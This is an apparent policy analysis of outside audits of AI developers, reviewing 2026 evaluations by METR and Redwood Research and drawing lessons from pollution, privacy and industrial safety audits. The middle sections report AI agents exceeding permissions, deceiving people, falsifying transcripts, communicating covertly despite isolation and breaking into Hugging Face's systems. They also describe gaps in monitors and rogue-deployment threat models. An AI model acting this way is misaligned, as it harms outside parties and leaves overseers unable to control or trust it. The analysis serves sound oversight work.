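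In practice, developers have had more freedom than that. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, the terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. The published report explained the significance of the redactions. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, that report left out some supporting context without publicly marking each omission.

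Every removal from the published report should leave a visible mark and a reason, such as "security", because readers otherwise can't tell that anything is missing. The auditor should also state whether the removals affect the conclusions, since readers can't tell whether a black bar covers the name of a server or the fact that an unapproved model ran there for nine days. The contract should forbid the developer from editing that statement.

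Even then, readers have to trust the auditor's view of what is material. A regulator with both versions of the report could check that view, but Illinois gives its officials no right to the full version. The auditor could at least publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report. A court or regulator that later obtained the report could then confirm that nobody had changed it since the auditor signed it.

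### When a finding can't wait for the report

Suppose the auditor discovers on the second day of the audit that an unapproved model is still running with access to the company's training systems. Publishing this in three months would be too late, and publishing it immediately could help an attacker. The auditor needs a contact who has the power to stop the model.

METR's report on its March 2026 pilot at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for acting on the findings. Anthropic still fixed one gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it, but METR would have had no agreed next step if Anthropic had refused.

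Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that an auditor start with a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This is quick, but an audit of approvals may cover that person's own decisions, in which case the auditor should go straight to the board or another oversight body. The board has more power to overrule managers, if its members are independent enough to use it. The researchers also suggest that an auditor could take exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety or a possible breach of the law, to a government body in a largely unredacted report. They expect this last step to be hard to establish while the reviews are voluntary, because it makes companies less willing to take part.

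They don't specify what should trigger each step. A trigger such as "serious concerns" would invite a dispute when action is urgent, so the contract could set deadlines instead. For example, the auditor might tell the board if an unapproved model was still running 24 hours after the first warning, and the government if it was still running after 72 hours. An auditor who visits once a year may not see whether anyone acted, so the company should have to send proof of the fix.

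The contract should also preserve any legal right individual auditors have to report serious dangers directly to the authorities. Without that exception, a confidentiality agreement could leave an auditor nobody to tell about a grave problem if their own firm preferred to keep the client.

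## What have outside reviews of AI developers found so far?

Two developers, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, had promised by 2025 to have outsiders check whether they follow their own safety frameworks, according to Homewood and colleagues. METR is an obvious candidate for this work because it has reviewed several developers. Its *Updates* page lists ten reviews and evaluations of developers from October 2025 to November 2026, but METR describes none of them there as a check on compliance with a framework. Another firm may have done the promised reviews, and a promise to commission a review doesn't necessarily include a promise to publish it.

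METR (2026) stated in September that its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was "not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Much of the public evidence about how developers govern their internal models therefore comes from reviews designed to answer other questions. The table lists METR's main reviews from 2026. Redwood Research took part in both visits to OpenAI.

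| Published | Developer | What the reviewers had | What they wanted to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One person on site for three weeks | Would the monitors catch a misbehaving internal agent? |
| May | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal models and non-public information | Could internal agents start operating without permission? |
| August | OpenAI | Three people on site for six days, with transcripts and interviews | What did the agents do in the Hugging Face incident, and why? |
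| September | Anthropic | Remote access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days | Would the model dramatically speed up Anthropic's research? |
| October | Anthropic | The internal version of the company's August risk report | Does its argument about misaligned models hold up? |
| October | OpenAI | Two people for three weeks | Would the monitors catch a misbehaving internal agent? |
| November | Anthropic | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | How much is AI speeding up research, and how risky is that? |

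None of these questions is about whether staff followed the company's rules. An auditor with only records and interviews could have contributed little to the September evaluation, which mainly measured a model's capabilities. The same auditor could have answered parts of the other questions and, in some cases, checked things that METR did not.

### Four developers in one month

METR assessed four companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public details it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report on all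 four. Because METR was assessing companies and not a particular model, it could repeat the exercise without waiting for a release, and it tentatively planned to do so in late 2026.

METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) lists what went into each. METR judged means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It judged motive from incidents in which agents had deceived people or overstepped their instructions, including some that the companies had reported to it privately. It judged opportunity from its own experiments, the exercise at Anthropic and the companies' descriptions of their monitoring.

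METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

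An auditor could not have reached this conclusion from records, because so much of the evidence came from running the models. But an auditor could have checked some claims that METR took on the companies' word. For example, the case that monitoring was likely to work rested partly on the companies' statement that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An auditor could compare that statement with the training settings. The statement also doesn't rule out accidents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that a configuration error caused the contents of a model's scratchpad to affect its rewards in 8% of training episodes. A mistake like that could make written reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing, even though the company's statement would still be true.

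The companies also kept some power over the exercise. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR announcing it before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report offers little help to a regulator or insurer who wants to know which of the four manages its internal models worst.

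### Three weeks with Anthropic's monitors

The exercise at Anthropic in March began separately, after someone on the company's staff suggested it. A METR employee acted as a misbehaving agent and found several previously unknown weaknesses, both in what the monitors covered and in what they recognised as harmful. But the employee's own notes and brainstorming were not monitored, and METR thinks the monitors would have caught the employee almost immediately if they had been. An AI model has to do much of its planning in written reasoning that monitors can read, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

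That reassurance depends on models continuing to plan in writing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI's Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, so the conclusion from March may already be weaker for newer models.

An auditor could have found the gaps in coverage from records, but finding the failures of recognition took a test like this one or the October exercise at OpenAI. But an auditor of process would have been most useful for checking what staff did with the monitors' warnings, and METR's account of its work at Anthropic doesn't mention any test of that.

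### Six days at OpenAI

The July incident at OpenAI involved an unreleased model of a kind that pre-release reviews never cover. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that only a few of its staff used. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards turned off for testing.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents had done. METR planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, first to answer their questions about how it had put the data together and then to give them a more complete set. OpenAI had originally selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to leave out agents that had helped in less obvious ways. On the second return visit, it added an overlapping set of 1,196, selected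 because the agents had used a message board they had made themselves, which brought the total to about 1,300.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test with many impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the test was scored. This fits METR's finding from the spring that agents overstepped to complete tasks, not to gain power.

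OpenAI had deactivated the research model, so the investigators could not query it and worked from transcripts, the message board and conversations with nine researchers. This was close to an audit from records, although the records covered agents' behaviour, not managers' decisions. It worked fairly well, as the investigators could reconstruct the main events in order and quote the agents' reasons for taking part.

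It also showed how much effort such records take. To find out how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that they had "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues put the missing share at around 10%. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The estimate also covers only the main message board, and the agents sometimes communicated elsewhere. Much of the missing activity was lost by accident, for instance when a run ended early, but agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

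Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read them. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free. The total, around $300 a transcript, is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a whole audit at their lowest assurance level to cost. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only partly check. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had sometimes misled the investigators. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no one could have read that much in six days.

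### What OpenAI knew before the attack

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the start of the agreed period, though nearly all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. The limit on subject matter, which excluded OpenAI's own investigation process, its planned fixes and earlier incidents during training, was more important than the limit on dates. Readers therefore depend mainly on the technical report OpenAI published the same day to learn how staff handled the warnings. METR did not see that report beforehand or check its claims.

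The table sets out OpenAI's account next to questions that an auditor of governance could have asked.

| Date in 2026 | What happened, according to OpenAI | What an auditor would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Whom did the team tell? |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to similar activity in a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that they need not stop it | What rule did they apply, and could they have stopped it? |
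| 5 July | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, and shut it down | Who reported this to senior managers? |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | Who approved the restart, and what did that person know? |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Which control should have detected this? |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July | Why did this take nine days from the start of the break-in? |

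OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. That information did not reach the people who could have acted on it. An auditor could use alerts, staff messages and the approval to restart the tests to establish this and to find where the information stopped being passed on. This is the clearest case so far in which an audit of records would have answered an important question that the outside reviewers were not asked to consider.

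It is harder to say whether an audit in the spring would have prevented the attack. If OpenAI had no rule about when on-call staff must stop a test, the decision on 27 June didn't break one, and an auditor might have noticed the missing rule only by also examining how the controls were designed.

OpenAI has since introduced a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive a severe warning and can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is also writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop or restart work. An auditor could easily test the 30-minute rule by comparing the time of each severe warning with the time of the pause. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company judged this after it knew what to look for.

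During the shutdown that followed, staff had reported by 23 July that all work using this family of research models had stopped. OpenAI then found another version still running, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. A search of the usage logs for every version in the family could have found it.

### How a 0.1% figure can mislead

OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic was unmonitored, but the monitors that read their reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI explains that its monitoring of reasoning had historically concentrated on agents that staff used for coding, and less on research work. The figure can still be true if it did not cover those tests.

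An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

| Kind of work | Agent runs | Runs without monitoring | Share without monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding for staff | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Cybersecurity tests | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100% |
| Both | 10,050,000 | 60,000 | 0.6% |

If the company measures only coding, it can truthfully report 0.1%, and an auditor who recalculated that figure from the logs would confirm it. Including all activity raises the figure to only 0.6%, which most readers would also find reassuring. Even then, a single average hides the risk from the tests, which are a tiny part of all activity but probably the most dangerous part, since the company is asking capable models to break into software with some safeguards off.

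The unit also matters, because if the company counts runs, a long and dangerous one has the same weight as a trivial one. A run in the Hugging Face incident could last for millions of tokens, while a coding request might take a few thousand.

An auditor should therefore ask for a separate figure for each kind of work, starting from a list of everything that runs agents instead of the monitoring team's list. For the riskiest kinds, the report should state whether monitoring was on at all. It should also name the type of monitoring, because OpenAI's tests did have some: its ordinary security tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Monitors that also read the agents' reasoning would have given staff an earlier and clearer warning, but staff would still have needed a rule requiring them to act on it.

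### Anthropic's incidents and its August risk report

Anthropic's incidents involved a different part of governance, because the company had meant to isolate its test machines from the internet but failed. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that the break-ins at three other organisations initially went undetected, and that Anthropic disclosed them after OpenAI had disclosed its own. An auditor could have checked the machines' settings and searched the network logs, where a single outside connection from a test machine would have shown that the isolation had failed.

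The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons is a similar case. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company had not noticed the gap earlier and, after disclosing it, retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". The earlier assessment had relied partly on a safeguard that was off for some of the traffic, but someone who read only the company's argument at the time would have had little reason to doubt it.

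METR's two published reviews of the August report dealt with other parts of it, and with very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while it reviewed their text. Experts who read only the report can judge whether its conclusion follows from the stated facts, but not whether those facts are right. An auditor with the underlying records could check the facts, for example by finding out whether the monitoring that the report describes was switched on during the period it covers.

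Anthropic also included a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment. Claude's review may have caught some mistakes, but because it is not an outside review, an auditor should not count it as independent evidence.

METR had much more information for its review of the report's section on automated research, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

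An auditor limited to records could have confirmed that Anthropic considered the threshold, and who made the decision and when. But the auditor would have struggled to see that the answer was doubtful, because that required people who understood AI research and had data on how fast it was progressing. This seriously limits process audits, since a company's rules often depend on how it classifies a model. If managers wrongly decide that a model is below a threshold, staff can follow every rule for such models and the auditor will find no exceptions. The auditor should at least report that the company classified the model itself, and mention any outside expert who disagreed.

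Readers can't fully judge this disagreement because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's accompanying assessment of how much AI was speeding up research. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

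## How far can auditors paid by the company be trusted?

An AI developer that needs an outside auditor under the Illinois Act or the White House accord will choose the auditor, pay the fee and be able to hire someone else the next year. An auditor who expects to lose the client after a harsh report therefore has a reason to write a mild one. That reason is unusually strong here because only six companies signed the accord, so a specialist firm that upset one of them could lose a sixth of its market.

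Working without a fee removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on the developer. A non-profit evaluator such as METR still needs the developer to give it access, and the developer can decline to invite it back.

Auditors also have reasons to be honest, such as their reputation, their licence and the risk of a lawsuit. The best evidence on which motives are stronger comes from factories in India.

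### The pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent the results to the regulator.

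This system's rules included several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

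The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four parts and left the rest under the existing one.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
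3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The colleges also repeated measurements at some of the other plants, without warning the auditors that they might, to find out how honest the unreformed audits were. Auditors in the old system had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded it.

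| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Amount by which auditors overstated compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some continued, as the first two rows show.

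Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 that took part in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' work across the two systems and still found more truthful reporting in the reformed one. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the dirtiest plants, and in the year before the study it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Better audits therefore changed behaviour where managers had good reason to fear the results. A leading AI developer would probably fear the fines in Illinois much less.

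The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. There is some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. Certification and rotation weren't enough by themselves under the old system.

The method would transfer well to some parts of an AI audit. A second team could recheck whether an approval came before a model's first use, as the colleges rechecked a chimney. A judgement, such as whether a retrained model counted as new, would be harder to recheck. Two honest auditors might disagree about that, and if their pay depended on agreeing, they might just learn to guess each other's answers.

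### PwC and Facebook

Facebook's privacy assessments resemble the assurance AI developers would be buying, since an accounting firm examined a technology company's internal controls. Under a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, Facebook had to run a privacy programme and commission an outside assessment every two years. The Daily Herald reported that Facebook chose PwC, though the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the newspaper that the country had been trying to do this "on the cheap".

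PwC's report on the two years to 11 February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to provide reasonable assurance of protecting users' information. The opinion was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", as quoted in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018).

In December 2015, well within that period, Facebook executives learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data. The SEC (2019), which regulates American securities markets, put the number of users at about 30 million and alleged that Facebook did not disclose the transfer to investors until March 2018. CBS News noted that the heavily redacted report found no problems, and that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the incident. More testing would help only if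 PwC didn't know, in which case its tests had missed something its client's executives knew. If PwC did know, it must have decided that the incident did not change its opinion.

PwC did test Facebook's controls, but the weakness lay partly in the criteria it used, which Facebook's managers had written. These criteria were the nine assertions that defined Facebook's privacy programme, and 61 controls supported them, according to the company's letter to the FTC (Facebook, 2015). *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) quotes a security expert who compares this kind of certificate to a high jump over a bar that the jumper has designed. Google's assessments under a similar order covered only seven points, including whether the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it.

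Gray also calls such assessments circular, because the assessor certifies what management has asserted. She is right that the method rarely finds a company's blind spots, since managers don't write assertions about risks they have overlooked, though "circular" seems a little unfair to an assessor that tests the controls. Gray had worked at the FTC and was by then at DuckDuckGo, a Google rival, but anyone can check her description of the assessments against the published versions.

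PwC's assessment of Facebook was also narrow in scope. When the FTC asked in 2015 how far it covered companies that Facebook had bought, PwC answered that it had left out affiliates that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. PwC addressed this answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook passed it on to the FTC. PwC wasn't hiding anything, since it offered to speak to the FTC directly, but the FTC had to learn the scope of an assessment meant to serve as its safeguard from the company being assessed. An assessment of an AI developer could similarly leave out a subsidiary that runs research models.

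The FTC was partly to blame, since an auditor's caveat is useful only if someone reads it and follows it up. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, PwC's first assessment, in 2013, included a caveat about the makers of phones and other devices, some of which could retrieve data about users' friends.

PwC reached a very different conclusion about the next two years. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC told Facebook in June 2019 that it could not complete its work, but would have found the controls not effective enough if it had. Among other failures, Facebook had not properly designed the procedure that had mattered most in December 2015, which was for handling privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outsiders.

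By 2019 the scandal was public and the FTC had reopened its case. Facebook's controls may have got worse, PwC may have tested them harder, or a favourable report may have become riskier for PwC than a critical one. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, but the last is what one would expect if auditors respond to incentives.

The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion that July and changed the rules for its assessor. The FTC announced that the new order required the assessor to gather its own facts and do its own sampling and testing, and not to rely primarily on management's assertions. The assessor would report every quarter to a committee of Facebook's board, and the FTC could approve or remove the assessor (FTC, 2019). The order also barred Facebook from misleading the assessor.

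The first assessment under these rules, in 2021, was much more critical. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that the assessor found "gaps and weaknesses" and "substantial" shortfalls, though the explanation is blacked out in the published version. The new rules may not fully explain the criticism, because it would have been hard to find nothing wrong so soon after a $5 billion fine.

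### The safety review before the Longford explosion

A review can also fail because the reviewers look in the wrong place. On 25 September 1998, an explosion at Esso's Longford gas works in Victoria, Australia, killed two employees and injured eight. Much of the state lost its gas supply for 9 to 19 days. In Gas Plant 1, the oldest part of the works, pumps that circulated warm oil had stopped. A vessel that normally ran at about 100°C cooled to about −48°C, became brittle, and broke when workers restarted the flow of warm oil.

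Esso belonged to Exxon and used Exxon's safety management system, which specialists widely regarded as world-class. In March and April 1998, external assessors reviewed how Esso was applying the system and reported favourably. These assessors probably came from elsewhere in the Exxon group, so Longford is better evidence about the competence and scope of a review than about the effect of who paid for it.

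The coroner's findings, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, draw on a Royal Commission to report that Esso never carried out a hazard study of Gas Plant 1. In such a study, engineers ask what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature fell too low. Esso's rules required one for each major plant, and it had completed them for Gas Plants 2 and 3. It had budgeted for the Gas Plant 1 study every year from 1995 to 1998. The Royal Commission thought it "inconceivable" that the study would not have revealed factors that contributed to the accident.

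The assessors could have discovered that a hazard study was missing without understanding brittle steel, by taking a list of Esso's plants and asking for the study of each one. Auditors of an AI developer could similarly start from the usage logs rather than from the risk assessments on file.

An earlier review had made the gap worse. In 1994, a team assessing the risks at Gas Plant 1 concentrated on equipment failure and operator error because it expected a hazard study planned for 1995 to cover the rest. The next assessment was due in 1997, but Esso postponed it to 1999. AI reviews could easily go wrong in the same way. An auditor of governance might leave dangerous capabilities to an outside evaluator, who might leave internal agents to next year's review. Anyone who narrows a review because another is coming should make sure someone checks whether the later review took place.

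The existing documents also had gaps. The operating manual for Gas Plant 1 gave no instructions for a loss of warm oil, which an assessor could have discovered only by reading it. Operators had become used to running the plant with alarms on, and they rarely filed incident reports unless someone was hurt or something was damaged. An assessor who compared the alarms with the incident reports could have noticed this. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who wrote a book about the accident, lists deficient auditing among its causes, along with poor communication and a failure to heed warning signs.

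### Templated reports

In 2026, concern grew that some SOC 2 reports were templated, with much the same text for different companies. Sound audits can also produce similar wording, because many companies buy the same software and have the same controls. Identical test results, or tests of a control that the company doesn't have, would be much more suspicious.

A customer who reads one confidential report can't tell whether fifty other companies received the same one. A body that oversees auditors should compare reports across clients. Customers can at least look at the price, as in Gujarat. A firm offering a full audit of an AI developer for $30,000, a tenth of Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate, probably doesn't plan to do much testing.

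### When company-paid audits work

Auditors do sometimes criticise the companies that pay them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The first published reports, from late 2024, included negative conclusions about compliance with particular legal duties. The platforms chose the auditors, but the law set the duties and required the platforms to publish the reports and send them to regulators. Auditors find it harder to be lenient when a regulator can compare their report with its own investigation.

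The law also bars a firm from auditing a platform if it sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules are stricter than those in Illinois.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, examined seven American schemes that make companies meet security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that such a scheme needs an institution with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps. The study relied on case studies and interviews, so it doesn't measure how much audits contribute. But its conclusion fits the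 Gujarat experiment, in which the state already had pollution limits and penalties, and the researchers improved how compliance was verified.

By this standard, the White House accord has verification but no enforcement, and its requirements don't exist yet. Illinois has enforcement, but developers write most of the detailed requirements themselves, and no institution checks the auditors.

Mitch and colleagues also rated four ways to improve security at AI developers. Mandatory government standards rated highest for both security and likely compliance, but would burden companies the most. Making security a condition of selling to the federal government rated in the middle, because a developer could avoid the rules by not seeking government business. Industry-run certification rated "medium-low" on both measures, although companies might follow rules more sincerely if they had helped write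 them. Voluntary collaboration rated lowest. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they concern protection against theft and misuse, not internal approvals, but a developer would have much the same reasons to avoid a demanding audit of its approvals.

### Accountants, AI evaluators or both

Independence would be of little use if the auditors did not understand what they were looking at. The table compares the main candidates.

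| | Skill | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Good at sampling, tracing records and documenting evidence, but few staff understand frontier models | Professional rules apply, but a firm may also want to sell the developer tax or consulting work | Many staff, who would need training |
| AI evaluators | Can test models and monitors and judge whether a threshold makes sense, but most have little experience of formal audits | May take no fee, but depend on developers for access and may have friends or future employers there | Small teams, already in demand |
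| Mixed teams | Can cover both records and models | Each member needs a separate check for conflicts | Limited by the number of evaluators |

An accountant would probably be better at finding an approval with a false date, and an evaluator at finding a monitor that doesn't recognise sabotage, as METR's employee did at Anthropic. The Longford assessors needed both kinds of skill, because the records showed that a study was missing, but only someone who understood gas plants would have known how much that mattered.

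Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise. A mixed team seems the best choice for a leading developer, as long as one organisation is responsible for the overall conclusion. Otherwise the accountants could assume the evaluators had checked whether a retrained model was new, while the evaluators assumed this was a question about paperwork.

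The shortage of evaluators also means that time they spend matching approvals to logs reduces the time they have to test models. Accountants or the developer's internal auditors could do most of the matching and bring in evaluators for the difficult cases.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

The reforms that might reduce the conflict of interest have different weaknesses.

| Reform | What it would improve | Difficulty with AI developers |
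|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | Developers can't shop for a lenient one | Few firms are qualified, and some will have conflicts |
| Developers pay into a common fund | The auditor's income doesn't depend on pleasing the client | Someone has to set a fee that covers the work |
| Rotation | A new auditor may notice what the last one accepted | The new auditor has to learn complicated systems, and there may be nobody to rotate to |
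| Accreditation | Keeps out unqualified firms | There is no agreed standard to test them against |
| A body that inspects auditors | Catches auditors who skip the work | Its inspectors need access to the same secrets |

Random assignment worked in Gujarat, where there were dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. With six developers and perhaps a handful of competent auditors, a regulator might have only one or two firms to choose from. It would be easier to give the regulator a veto. The developer would propose an auditor, and the regulator could reject it or, as with Facebook after 2019, remove it later. Rules could also protect the auditor from dismissal by requiring the developer to hire it for, say, three years and to get the regulator's consent to end the contract early.

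A common fund for paying auditors is practical even with few companies. Each developer could pay according to the computing power it uses, and the fund could pay auditors a fixed rate. The fund's managers should not come from the developers, who might keep auditors' fees too low for thorough audits.

Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Disclosure is the easiest of these to implement, but it only warns readers about a conflict of interest without removing it.

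The proposed accreditation scheme would have several tiers of certificate and endorsements for particular specialities. A developer would learn more from this than from a state register, but Gujarat's auditors had certificates too. Accreditation can show that an auditor knows how to do the work, but someone still has to check that the auditor did it.

One proposal is a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would not eliminate bad audits, since PCAOB inspectors still find auditors who haven't tested their clients' data properly, but far fewer people would know about bad audits without inspections.

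The inspectors would have to work differently from the colleges in Gujarat. An auditor there submitted many readings, so one who regularly invented them was likely to be caught. If the colleges had a 20% chance of repeating each reading, an auditor who invented ten would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping detection. An AI auditor might write only one report a year, so if inspectors examined one report in five, a careless auditor would have an 80% chance of avoiding inspection that year.

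It would be better to recheck a part of every audit. Suppose an auditor has passed all 40 of a developer's approvals, but five of them were actually late. If inspectors recheck eight approvals at random, the probability that they find at least one of the five is

1 − (35/40 × 34/39 × … × 28/33) ≈ 69%.

Rechecking would take a modest amount of work and put the auditor at serious risk of exposure. The inspectors would need the original logs, so the developer would have to keep them until the inspection was over. Whoever does the rechecking should also be barred from competing for the audits, so that they gain nothing from discrediting a rival. The engineering colleges that did the rechecking in Gujarat were barred in this way.

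### Could a weak audit be worse than none?

Critics worried that Facebook's assessments protected the company more than its users. Gray warns that people may share personal information more readily because they believe the FTC is guarding it. The privacy specialist Bob Gellman, quoted in IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, warned that an assessment "can be worthless" if the company has too much control over it. Such an assessment could even do harm, for instance if legislators drop a stricter rule because an audit already exists.

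Even a weak audit has some value, because managers have to make written statements and staff have to keep records, and an investigator can use both later. PwC's 2017 opinion did not protect Facebook from a $5 billion fine two years later. A weak audit is probably better than none if nobody treats it as proof of safety, but that is hard to ensure once a company can advertise that it passed.

The danger grows if the law rewards the company for passing. California's SB 813 originally offered certified developers legal protection, which would have made a lenient certifier more valuable to them than a strict one. Gray proposes that the FTC make clear that merely obtaining an assessment does not protect a company from enforcement. Illinois could do the same for its audits, at least until someone inspects the auditors. A developer could still show a court the evidence behind a favourable report,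 but the auditor's signature alone would not be a defence.
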